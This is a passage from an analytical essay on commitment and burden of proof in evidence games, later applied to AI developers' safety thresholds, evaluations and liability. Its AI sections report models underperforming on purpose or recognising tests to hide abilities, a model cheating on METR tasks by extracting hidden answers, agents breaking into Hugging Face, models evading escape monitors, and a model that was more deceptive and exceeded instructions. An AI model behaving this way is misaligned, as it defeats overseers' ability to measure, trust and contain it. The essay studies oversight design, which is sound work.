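The main results differ in how far they relax these conditions. *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) covers decisions to accept or refuse a request. According to Hart and colleagues, Sher (2011) extended the result to more than two options, as long as the decision-maker's payoff is concave, meaning that each step up in the reward adds less to the payoff than the one before. Ben-Porath and colleagues allow several parties to compete, as when university departments all want the same new post. They also allow people to have opposite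 preferences, as when some employees would hate a task that their colleagues would enjoy. They predict that a decision-maker in these situations would spend nothing to gain the power to commit.

### Announcing a rule without being bound by it

The best rule may still be hard to guess, so announcing it can help. In an example adapted from Glazer and Rubinstein, a machine's maker has five test results, each equally likely to be a pass or a fail. The machine deserves a licence if at least three are passes, but the panel has time to look at only two results. If the panel licenses every machine whose maker can show two passes, it wrongly licenses those with exactly two, which account for 10 of the 32 possible combinations of results.

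The panel can do better by dividing the tests into two groups, one with tests 1 to 3 and one with tests 4 and 5, and accepting a machine only if it shows two passes from the same group. A machine with three or more passes always has such a pair. Only 4 of the 10 combinations with exactly two passes have one, so the panel is wrong in 4 of the 32 possible combinations, and no rule does better. Of the 20 combinations it accepts, 16 deserve a licence, so the panel has little reason to regret the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that in any yes-or-no problem with finitely many possible situations, people can behave so that the decision-maker still wants to follow the best rule after seeing the evidence.

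But people might also behave differently. In another of their examples, a television producer wants a guest with strong political views. Twenty per cent of the candidates are hawks, 20 per cent are doves, 30 per cent have no views and can only stay silent, and 30 per cent are pretenders who can talk like either a hawk or a dove. The best rule is to invite anyone who expresses a view, which is a mistake only with the pretenders. If half of the pretenders talk like doves, a candidate who talks like a dove has a 20/35, or 57 per cent, chance of being a real one, so the producer is happy to invite him.

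If candidates expect her to turn everyone away, though, they have no reason to say anything. She may then suspect that anyone who does speak is a pretender, so she turns everyone away and is wrong 40 per cent of the time instead of 30. Neither she nor the candidates then have any reason to change. A believable announcement could move everyone to the better outcome, and she would then be content to keep her word.

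Hart and colleagues rule out such bad outcomes by assuming that people reveal the whole truth when hiding it gains them nothing, and that the decision-maker takes unexpected evidence at face value. These assumptions are plausible for a dean looking at an acceptance letter, but less so for an agency with a reputation for ignoring what applicants send.

They also apply their result to the right to remain silent. In the United States, judges and juries may not hold a defendant's silence against him. A careful court would draw an inference from that silence, and in the model no commitment improves on a careful court, so Hart and colleagues conclude that the law should allow the inference. English law has moved in this direction since 1994. A suspect may now harm his defence if he fails to mention something under questioning and later relies on it in court. But the conclusion is premature, because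 the model takes as given who is guilty and what evidence exists, and so leaves out any effect of the rule on how the police question people.

The outcome can be bad even when commitment has no value. *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020) gives an example from aircraft certification. Half of all new designs are good. Manufacturers of bad designs have evidence of a fault two thirds of the time, and the regulator wants to approve a design only if it is at least two thirds likely to be good. If manufacturers disclosed every fault they knew of, a design with no disclosed fault would be 75 per cent likely to be good, and the regulator would approve it. But manufacturers would then hide their evidence, and that likelihood would fall to 50 per cent. The regulator therefore rejects every design. No promise about how it will treat the evidence can improve on that, so it needs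 the power to compel disclosure.

### When binding oneself helps

Glazer and Rubinstein also give an abstract example with three options in which commitment does help. It could describe a doctor with 100 patients, 40 with illness A and 60 with illness B. The right drug does a patient 1 unit of good, the wrong drug does 1 unit of harm, and giving no drug has no effect. Every patient prefers drug A to drug B, and drug B to no drug. Patients with illness B have a test result that they can hide, and patients with illness A can prove nothing.

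The doctor's best fixed rule is to give drug B to patients who show the result and no drug to the rest. Patients with illness B then show it, and she does 60 units of good. But she then knows that everyone else has illness A and wants to give them drug A. If patients expect her to do so, those with illness B will hide their results. If she can't commit to the rule, the best she can do is give everyone drug B, for a total of 60 − 40 = 20. The third condition fails here because drug B is closer to drug A than no drug is in the patients' ranking, but is worse than no drug for someone with illness A.

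*The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a more general test. Under fairly broad assumptions, a decision-maker does not need to commit if slightly changing her best committed rule changes her results only slightly. In the medical example, the doctor could improve on her fixed rule by giving drug A to a few randomly chosen patients who show nothing. As she raises their number, the patients with illness B keep showing their results until the chance of getting drug A by hiding them is attractive enough. Then they all hide them at once, and the doctor's results drop suddenly. Commitment can be valuable when the best rule is right at the point where such a drop occurs. Hancart uses a similar lottery to show that the result of Ben-Porath and colleagues can fail when different types of people value the same outcomes differently.

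Effects on conduct are the most important reason to commit to a rule, but they don't always make commitment necessary. In one of Hancart's examples, a manager invests in one of two products, and an employee who likes only one of them decides whether to improve his skills. He won't improve them if she chooses the other product. But his skills matter little when she invests little, so her results never drop suddenly, and she gains nothing by committing.

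The licensing authority was in a similar position when makers could choose whether to build a safe machine. It needed makers to believe its announcement, but it did not need a binding rule to make it follow through. If makers expect a licence for passing the inspection, a machine that passes is about 91 per cent likely to be safe and one that fails about 23 per cent, so the authority wants to do what it announced. If makers expect refusal, none builds a safe machine, so refusal is correct.

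A decision-maker needs to bind herself in advance when a product's maker designs its own tests. *Costly Evidence and the Value of Commitment* (Preusser 2022) studies a party that can choose, at a cost, how spread out the possible test results will be. Without commitment, the decision-maker is typically no better off than if she ignored the evidence, like the judge facing the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model. The best rule to commit to sets a higher bar than she would prefer after seeing the results. Less obviously, it may also require her to accept some very bad results.

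Suppose a regional government wants a grant that would cost an agency 60, for a project now worth 50 to the agency. By spending 6, the region can make a risky improvement that is equally likely to raise the project's value to 100 or destroy it. The region values the grant at 10. If the agency funds only successes, the region would spend 6 for an expected benefit of 5, so it does nothing. If the agency also promises to fund one failure in four, the expected benefit rises to 6.25 and the region makes the improvement. The agency then gains an average of 0.5 × 40 − 0.125 × 60 = 12.5, instead of zero.

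After a failure, the agency will not want to pay 60 for a worthless project. Preusser considers this kind of promise unrealistic in court, where it could mean convicting people who are probably innocent, and recommends looking for other instruments. For example, if the agency could observe the region's spending, it could reimburse slightly more than 1 of the 6.

Commitment can also help when a party presents its evidence one piece at a time. *Essays on Communication in Game Theory* (Honryo, 2012) describes an entrepreneur trying to persuade an investor, where each piece of evidence takes effort from both. If the investor insists on a large amount of good evidence, only entrepreneurs who have it will start presenting. But then she knows all she needs to after seeing the first good piece, and checking the rest wastes time. If she stops checking, entrepreneurs with weak projects will start presenting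 too.

Her best commitment is to accept at random after each piece of evidence, with a probability just low enough to discourage weak projects. This can leave both sides better off by avoiding failed attempts that cost them both money. Requiring a fixed number of pieces is simpler. It is better for her than no commitment if evidence is cheap for the entrepreneur to present, but it can be worse if evidence is expensive. An entrepreneur who knows the full cost in advance may not start, whereas one who always hopes the next piece will be enough may end up spending more than the deal is worth.

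### An experiment on lying aversion

The dean's example assumes that professors hide bad evidence whenever doing so benefits them. Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, used a simple laboratory game of this kind to test the prediction that commitment makes no difference. One person held evidence and could disclose or withhold it but not invent it. The other set that person's reward and wanted it to match the true value. Osun and Ozbay compared two versions of the game. In one, the second person had to fix in advance the reward for every possible disclosure, including no disclosure. In the other, the second person chose the reward after seeing what, if anything, the first had disclosed.

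Rewards were higher with commitment and matched the true values more closely, although the theory predicted no difference. Osun and Ozbay attribute this to lying aversion. Some people will show bad evidence even if it lowers their reward, and someone who can commit can take advantage of that.

In the dean's example, suppose that hiding a rejection letter feels as bad to a professor as losing 15 in salary. Without commitment, the dean would pay 30 to anyone who showed a letter and 50 to anyone who showed nothing. The difference of 20 outweighs the discomfort, so professors hide their letters. If she can commit, she can promise 40 for showing a letter and 55 for showing nothing. The difference is then 15, which no longer outweighs the discomfort, so professors show their letters. Those without letters are underpaid by 5 instead of 10, and those with letters are overpaid by 10 instead of 20.

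This explains the better match but not the higher rewards, since the average salary of these 75 professors is 50 either way. The dean also has to keep her promise, even though she would rather pay 30 than 40 once she has seen a letter. It is uncertain how far the result applies to companies, where the person who would feel bad about hiding a test report may not be the one who decides whether to send it.

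### The temptation to deviate

According to the slides of the *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a decision-maker in economic models without evidence usually gets people to tell the truth by committing to a response that will be inefficient afterwards. The same problem arises with any rule meant to influence conduct or the search for evidence. By the time of the decision, people have already acted and gathered their evidence, and punishing them or refusing their claims cannot change that, so the decision-maker would rather follow its current belief about the case.

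This temptation is stronger the more often the rule requires a decision that looks wrong. The 93.75 per cent licensing threshold never requires one if makers believe the authority will keep to it, because every machine that passes their tests is then likely enough to be safe and every machine that fails is unsafe. Suppose that one year the makers doubt the authority and all choose tests that make a passing machine only 80 per cent likely to be safe. On average, 37.5 machines pass, of which 7.5 are unsafe. Licensing them leads to a loss of 22.5 and refusing them to a loss of 30, so giving in reduces that year's loss by 7.5. But if makers aim for 75 per cent from then on, the authority will lose 30 every year instead of 6. The authority therefore has good reason to hold firm if it expects many more applications, but none if it is about to close.

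The best rule in the deterrence example is much harder to keep. Judges must fine people who are on average only 17 per cent likely to be guilty, and must keep doing so even when everyone believes the rule will be enforced, because innocent people continue to produce suspicious evidence. In each case, the judge can reasonably think that one acquittal will hardly affect what anyone expects, but the rule disappears if every judge reasons that way.

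### What holds a rule in place

Hart and colleagues list constitutions, statutes, legal doctrines and precedents as the ways a legal system commits itself. A statute takes the choice of standard away from the judge, as New York's did in *Winship*. A legislature can also change its mind, but it does so slowly, which makes its promises more believable.

Precedent binds lower courts more firmly than the court that set it. It can also work through a judge's reputation. Preusser suggests that prosecutors will bring better evidence to a judge known from earlier rulings for being tough on overeager prosecutors, because they know that barely sufficient evidence will not persuade that judge.

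Appeals correct a court that openly applies the wrong standard, as in *E.M.D. Sales*. They are much less effective against a jury that hears the right instruction and then applies its own standard, because juries usually give no reasons. In the United States, the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. A court reviewing the evidence behind a conviction asks only whether a rational jury could have reached it, so it usually won't correct a jury that was somewhat too easily convinced.

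All these devices separate the person who sets the rule from the person who applies it. A company that can rewrite its own safety policy has no such separation. Another approach is to appoint someone who would make the desired decisions without being bound. An official who thinks that wrongly licensing a machine is 15 times as bad as wrongly refusing one will apply a 93.75 per cent threshold without a promise to do so. But the official will also demand 93.75 per cent when makers cannot influence the tests and the right threshold is 75 per cent.

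Rigid rules work badly when circumstances change. Suppose a statute fixes the licensing threshold at 93.75 per cent, and the cost of a test then rises from 32 to 35 per cent of a licence's value. Makers stop testing, and the authority loses 30. If the authority could lower the threshold to about 85.7 per cent, 35 machines would pass, 5 of them unsafe, and the authority would lose 15.

The statute could contain a formula instead of a number, so that the threshold falls when tests become more expensive. Makers would have a reason to exaggerate their costs, so the authority would need independent cost data. The authority could also review the threshold at fixed intervals and apply changes only to tests that have not yet begun. Makers who have already paid for a test could then rely on the old rule. But if the authority lowers the threshold at every review, makers may learn to delay their tests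 until the next one.

### Whether decision-makers apply the standard they are given

Even a rule that nobody can change may not have the intended effect if people interpret it differently. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein reported a survey of his fellow federal trial judges in New York. Nearly all of them put preponderance at 50 or 51 per cent, but their figures for proof beyond reasonable doubt ranged from 76 to 95 per cent. Under the error-cost formula, a judge at the bottom of that range treats a wrongful conviction as about three times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and one at the top treats it as 19 times as bad. The judges in McCauliff's larger survey disagreed about "clear and convincing" too.

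Judges may not apply the standards the way they describe them in these surveys. Kagehiro and Stanton (1985), in *Legal vs. Quantified Definitions of Standards of Proof*, looked at verdicts instead. They gave mock jurors civil cases with one of three standards, defined either in the usual legal language or as a probability of 51, 71 or 91 per cent. A stricter standard reliably led to fewer verdicts for the plaintiff only when it was defined as a probability.

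The mock-juror result is a serious problem for any attempt to influence conduct by rewording a standard. But mock jurors decide without real consequences, and the result concerns only fine differences in wording. A change in who carries the burden of persuasion, which reversed the outcome in *Schaffer*, is easier to follow than a change in the degree of certainty required.

A licensing authority can use numbers more easily than a court. It could also ask its examiners to write down, before they decide on a licence, how likely the machine is to be safe, and give some of the same files to several examiners. If an examiner licenses machines that she herself rated at 65 per cent, she is not applying the 75 per cent threshold. If she follows the threshold but her colleagues give the same files very different ratings, makers still cannot predict what evidence will be enough.

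## Applying the analysis to developers' claims that an AI system is safe

An AI developer has to decide several times whether a model is safe enough for the next step, such as more training, use by its own staff or release to the public. Each decision needs an acceptance rule. The licensing authority in the earlier examples was separate from the makers, but an AI developer usually writes the rule, runs most of the tests and judges the results itself.

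### Danger shown, or danger not ruled out

Large developers build their safety policies around capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also set conditions for halting development if the safeguards are not good enough.

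A policy can require stronger safeguards once tests show that a model has crossed a threshold, or require them unless tests show that it has not. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is strong, but if nobody has tested the model, only the second rule requires the stronger safeguards.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, chose the second rule. Its policy in 2025 required stronger protections if a model reached a threshold, or if Anthropic had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic scientific education obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first time this rule mattered. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had been far enough below the threshold. Its successor, Claude Opus 4,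 did clearly better on related tasks, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, so it released the model with the stronger protections and said it might remove them if further tests showed they were unnecessary.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main risk levels. A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical needs them during development too. Coulton (2025) reported in December 2025 that OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk. Two months later, as a precaution, the company treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High for cybersecurity.

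OpenAI applied the same approach to the Critical level in August 2026. For cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for a coming model called Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent. On 1 September, after more tests, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold. Requiring proof first would have delayed the safeguards by 25 days, during which staff were using and training the model.

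Taken literally, "cannot rule out" would apply to almost any model, because no test is perfect. A developer that uses the phrase must have some limit in mind below which it would consider the danger ruled out. Neither company gave that limit as a number in its announcement.

### What a clean test result is worth

Suppose a developer will release a model without extra safeguards only if the probability that it has a dangerous capability is below 10 per cent. The error-cost formula gives this limit when releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is nine times as bad as putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one.

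Of every 100 models like this one, 20 have the dangerous capability. A test raises an alarm for 80 per cent of the dangerous models and 10 per cent of the harmless ones, so it clears 4 dangerous models and 72 harmless ones. A cleared model therefore has a 4 in 76, or 5.3 per cent, chance of being dangerous, and the developer can release it.

Now suppose the test catches only 40 per cent of dangerous models. The testers may have given the model poor tools or too few attempts (weak elicitation), or the model may have underperformed on purpose. The test now clears 12 dangerous models and the same 72 harmless ones. A cleared model has a 12/84, or 14.3 per cent, chance of being dangerous, so the developer should keep the safeguards. The reported result is the same in both cases. With these figures, a clean result is enough only if the test catches more than 60 per cent of dangerous models, so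 a developer relying on a clean result has to provide evidence about the test as well as the model.

| Rule, applied to 100 models | Dangerous models without safeguards | Harmless models with safeguards | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for every model | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Safeguards for no model | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| Safeguards after an alarm, better test | 4 | 8 | 44 |
| Safeguards after an alarm, weaker test | 12 | 8 | 116 |

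The figures assume that safeguards work and tests are free. The choice of rule also affects a developer's reasons to test well. After an alarm from the weaker test, a model is only 50 per cent likely to be dangerous, so a rule that requires danger to be more probable than not would never impose safeguards on the basis of this test. A developer could therefore avoid safeguards by testing badly. Under the 10 per cent limit, a developer that tests badly has to put safeguards on every model. This gives it a reason to pay for a better test, provided that someone checks the test's quality and the developer cannot repeat the test and report only the clean result.

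The harms at stake may justify a much lower limit. OpenAI's framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Suppose releasing a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1 per cent chance of causing $200 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $2 billion, and unnecessary safeguards cost $20 million. Wrongly omitting safeguards is then 100 times as bad as wrongly requiring them, and the limit is about 1 per cent. One clean result from the better test would not be enough. Two independent clean results would leave a 1.2 per cent probability that the model is dangerous, still slightly above the limit, and three would leave 0.3 per cent.

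But tests of the same model may not be independent. If one dangerous model in five can recognise every test and hide its abilities, at least 4 of the 20 dangerous models will always pass. The probability that a passing model is dangerous therefore cannot fall below 4/84, or 4.8 per cent, however many tests the developer runs. To show a lower probability, the developer would need another kind of evidence.

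OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reported that staff using a new model for long tasks had seen failures that the company's tests before deployment had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and restored limited use. Because the first users were employees and access was limited, the company discovered the weakness in its tests at relatively low risk.

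### How the scoring rule decides the finding

Even with a fixed threshold and a finished test, someone must decide how to score unusual behaviour. METR faced this problem in June 2026 when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 programming tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

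The model often cheated, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software, and calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
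|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | more than 270 hours | not given |

Suppose a policy required stronger safeguards at 30 hours. With cheating counted as failure, the estimate is well below that threshold, so a developer that waits for proof of danger would not strengthen its safeguards. A developer that strengthens them unless danger is ruled out would do so, because the interval extends to 40 hours. If METR discarded the cheating attempts or counted them as successes, the estimate would be above 30 hours and both developers would strengthen their safeguards.

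Counting cheating as failure makes sense for a customer who wants to know how much honest work the model can do. It is less suitable for deciding whether a model might be dangerous, because a model that cheats on a task may also have been able to do it properly. A court would normally hold missing evidence against the party that caused the gap. But the usual rule of scoring cheating as failure makes a model that cheats look less capable, which helps a developer that wants to stay below a threshold. For a safety decision, it would be better to decide in advance how to score cheating and to repeat the affected tasks with the loopholes closed.

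METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other test scores that OpenAI, whose model was under review, had supplied. The conclusion therefore depended mostly on METR's prior expectations about the model's capabilities.

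METR also found it reassuring that the model's misconduct was easy to see, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice something worse. It warned that if future models showed much less misconduct, that could be a bad sign, because they might have learned to avoid detection. If well-behaved models and models skilled at avoiding detection are equally likely to produce a clean record, the record has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's mind.

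### A presumption based on computing power

The European Union's AI Act (2024) avoids some of these problems by starting from a number that is easier to check. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a general-purpose model, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so poses systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission and may argue that its model is an exception. If it does not persuade the Commission, the presumption stands, so the burden of persuasion is on the developer. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

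Computing power is a rough guide to danger. A developer with better methods can train an equally capable model with less of it, and one near the limit has a reason to stay just under that limit. But the amount used is usually known before the model is tested, and the developer does not choose how to measure the model's abilities. The presumption also leads to duties such as testing, reducing risks and reporting serious incidents, not to a ban. Applying those duties to a harmless model does much less harm than banning it would, so weaker evidence can justify them. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses the European category and California's definition of frontier models to determine which of the company's models it covers.

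In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* recommended basing shared thresholds on a different number, perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and it may track ability more closely than computing power does. But it depends on the text used for the measurement, so a common authority would have to choose that text and keep it out of the training data.

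### What a safety case asks of a developer

A safety case addresses more of the developer's burden of proof than a list of test scores does, because the developer has to state its claim, present the evidence and explain why the evidence supports the claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Regulators of other dangerous technologies have long used such arguments. The format does not set a threshold, so the reviewer still has to decide what "acceptably safe" means.

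A safety case that relies on several safeguards should give evidence that they do not fail together. Suppose a dangerous model would escape from its isolated computer system 10 per cent of the time, and the monitors meant to detect escapes would fail 10 per cent of the time. If the two failures are independent, the model escapes unnoticed 1 per cent of the time. But a model capable enough to escape may also be good at avoiding the monitors. If they miss half of its escapes, it escapes unnoticed 5 per cent of the time.

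OpenAI turned to safety cases after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. OpenAI first paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), its largest planned run stayed on hold until smaller runs had produced more evidence that the model would behave as intended. This applied a "cannot rule out" rule to training. Under a similar rule for alarms during training, staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20 per cent to the computing needed for the activity it covered.

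In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The documentation would cover training, containment and monitoring. The paper called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", since AI developers cannot yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that developers should track how often models recognise tests and set the level of recognition that would block a run. Such a limit addresses the deliberate underperformance in the worked example.

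The proposal also includes rules for reviewing the safety case, according to Bu's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. Someone outside the group that wrote the case must write a dissent that looks for flaws, and the training team must answer it. Senior leaders then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. Auditors must have enough access to check the evidence, and the company must be ready to stop all affected runs if a new problem undermines the case.

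The dissenter partly fills the role of the opposing advocate that the licensing system lacked. The vetoes raise the threshold for approval. Suppose each reviewer would stop 10 per cent of safe runs and miss 40 per cent of unsafe ones. With three independent reviewers who each have a veto, the company stops about 27 per cent of safe runs and misses about 6 per cent of unsafe ones. If all three rely on the same faulty test, the improvement will be much smaller.

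In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz would add vetoes for the board and for technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power to stop a run. He also wants an attempt at misconduct to count as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. Otherwise, a company could cite a model's failed escape attempt as evidence of safety. He considers the proposal a large improvement but doubts that following all of it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently intelligent system.

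The September guidelines covered reinforcement learning but not the later use of a model. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. Reviewers can expect different evidence at each stage. A model in training has little contact with the outside world, so the company relies more on containment, but once a model is widely used, the model itself has to be reliable.

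### Outside evaluators

All these reviews could still fail if the people who review a model also want to release it. Outside evaluators can help, but their value depends on what they can see and publish.

METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published text. METR reported that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, so METR advised the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Anyone reading a favourable report under such terms has to ask whether an unfavourable one would have been published. If evaluators find a serious problem in 30 of 100 models and the developer blocks half of those reports, readers will see 85 reports, 82 per cent of them favourable, although only 70 per cent of the models had no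 serious problem. If the developer must announce each evaluation before it starts, readers will at least know that 15 reports are missing.

In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work with its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the task, the four organisations can see unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, and talk to staff. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own tests.

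Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims it will assess:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

The third claim depends on the fourth, because a record without any attempts means little if nobody could have detected them.

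OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can publish what employees told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal. These terms let OpenAI withhold evidence, but they also let readers see that it has done so and draw an inference.

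Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees. The developer also chooses its own evaluators. An evaluator that hopes for another contract may hesitate to publish a damaging report, even if the current contract permits it. A public body could reduce this problem by choosing the evaluators and charging developers for the work.

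### Whether a developer's promise holds

A developer's acceptance rule can influence its staff and competitors only if they expect the company to follow it even when doing so is expensive. In May 2025, Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In February 2026, it rewrote the policy and dropped the pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

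The case for the change is that a pause by one company may achieve little. Suppose a developer loses 30 units by pausing, and the pause would prevent 100 units of harm if no rival trained a similar model. If a rival is 80 per cent likely to train one anyway, the pause prevents only 20 units of harm on average, less than the developer loses. The developer would also lose influence over how the industry develops.

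The objection is that the company removed the promise for the situation where it was most likely to matter. A developer far ahead of its rivals loses little by pausing, so it hardly needs a promise to do so. Most developers are in a close race most of the time, and the new condition lets them continue when they are. Outsiders also cannot easily predict what lead a company will consider significant. If a rival was delaying its own work because it expected Anthropic to pause, it now has less reason to wait.

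OpenAI had included a similar exception when it updated its framework in 2025. It could adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it promised to announce any such adjustment publicly.

Earlier changes at Anthropic had already drawn criticism. Readers of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed whether the company had broken an older commitment by releasing Claude Opus 4 or had changed the commitment first. One reader pointed out that Anthropic had applied the stronger protections without deciding that the model had crossed the threshold. If some duties begin only when a model reaches a threshold, a company can apply the safeguards as a precaution while the other duties remain inactive for as long as it makes no decision. A deadline after which an undecided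 model counts as having crossed the threshold would prevent this.

OpenAI's decisions in 2026 provide some evidence that companies will accept competitive disadvantages for safety. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, and it later said that this had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. But its agents had just caused several public incidents, so it may have acted to protect its reputation or avoid legal trouble. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is weaker evidence, because a company would withhold a product that its customers would dislike even without a commitment. Tests had shown that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond its instructions, and Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business because the model would not have been good for users.

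### Who should have to prove the risk

OpenAI now supports putting the burden of proof on developers. Its November statement proposed that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before progressing past each capability threshold. It wants the rule to apply to every company, so that the more careful ones do not fall behind. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) had already asked the US Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capabilities.

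Florida's attorney general went further and asked a court to stop the development of ChatGPT until it has safeguards approved by a third party. The security researcher Sean Heelan, whom Mowshowitz quotes, objects to assuming that training must go ahead. He thinks developers should first guarantee that training will not interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in doing so is their problem. Mowshowitz would accept some risk if the developer could and did pay for any damage, but not if the damage could be unlimited.

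The opposing view is that regulators should first show that a model adds to existing risks. In an influential version of this argument, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that the relevant risk from openly released models is the risk they add to that of existing technology, such as search engines, and that research had not yet measured this added risk well. A developer that had to prove a model harmless in every possible use might never succeed, and the Supreme Court had a similar concern about the standard of proof in *Addington*. Large companies could afford the attempt more easily than small ones, and useful models might never be released.

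Hay and Spier's comparison of evidence costs helps to show who should carry the burden of proof. Suppose a developer can prove for 5 that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because it has the model and its records, while a regulator would have to spend 50 to prove that a model has one. If 20 per cent of models are dangerous, putting the burden on the regulator costs an average of 0.2 × 50 = 10 per model, and putting it on developers costs 0.8 × 5 = 4. If only 1 per cent are dangerous, the figures are 0.5 and about 5. At these costs, developers should carry the burden when more than about 9 per cent of models are dangerous. Hay and Spier's analysis assumes conclusive evidence, which AI tests do not provide, but it supports putting the burden on developers of the most capable models and not on everyone who trains a small one. A threshold based on computing power or test results can separate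 the two groups.

Another reason to put the burden on developers of the most capable models is that a mistaken refusal often causes only a delay, which matters in the weighing Kaplow recommends for future conduct. A developer can usually release a harmless model a few months later, after more tests, but nobody can recall the copies of a dangerous model that it has published for anyone to download.

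A law could also divide the burdens. The developer would have to produce its test results and give inspectors access to the model, and the regulator would have to persuade a court that the model is too dangerous. This would lower the regulator's costs without requiring the developer to prove that harm is impossible. This division works only if the regulator can act before release, since preparing a court case may take longer than the time between one model's release and the next.

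Added risk also needs to be measured against a fixed baseline. If five companies offer models that give attackers the same help, each can truthfully claim that withdrawing its model would change little. A rule that compares each model with its competitors would allow all five, and would become weaker with every release. Anthropic's 2025 weapons safeguards used a baseline that does not shift as competitors release new models. They targeted help beyond what people could already do without large language models.

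## Applying the analysis to claims that an AI system caused harm

A developer that has to prove its model safe before release can at least use its own records. After an accident, the victim usually has to prove her case, even though the developer has the records she would need to do it.

### Why a victim may be unable to prove her case

Suppose a woman with diabetes uses an AI app that tells her how much insulin to take. She follows its advice, loses consciousness and injures herself in a fall. Under ordinary product liability law, she has to prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her injury.

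The maker's logs may be the only full record of what data the app used and what the model calculated. The maker may have updated the model since, and even the same model may give a different answer if asked again. An expert who examined the model would find a huge set of numbers produced by training, not a faulty line of code. One bad answer does not prove a defect either, because a reasonably safe system will sometimes be wrong.

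Causation is just as difficult to prove. If users of the app collapse twice as often as similar people without it, about half of the users' collapses would have happened anyway. So the statistics alone give a 50 per cent chance that the app caused a particular user's collapse.

### Which software the EU's new rules cover

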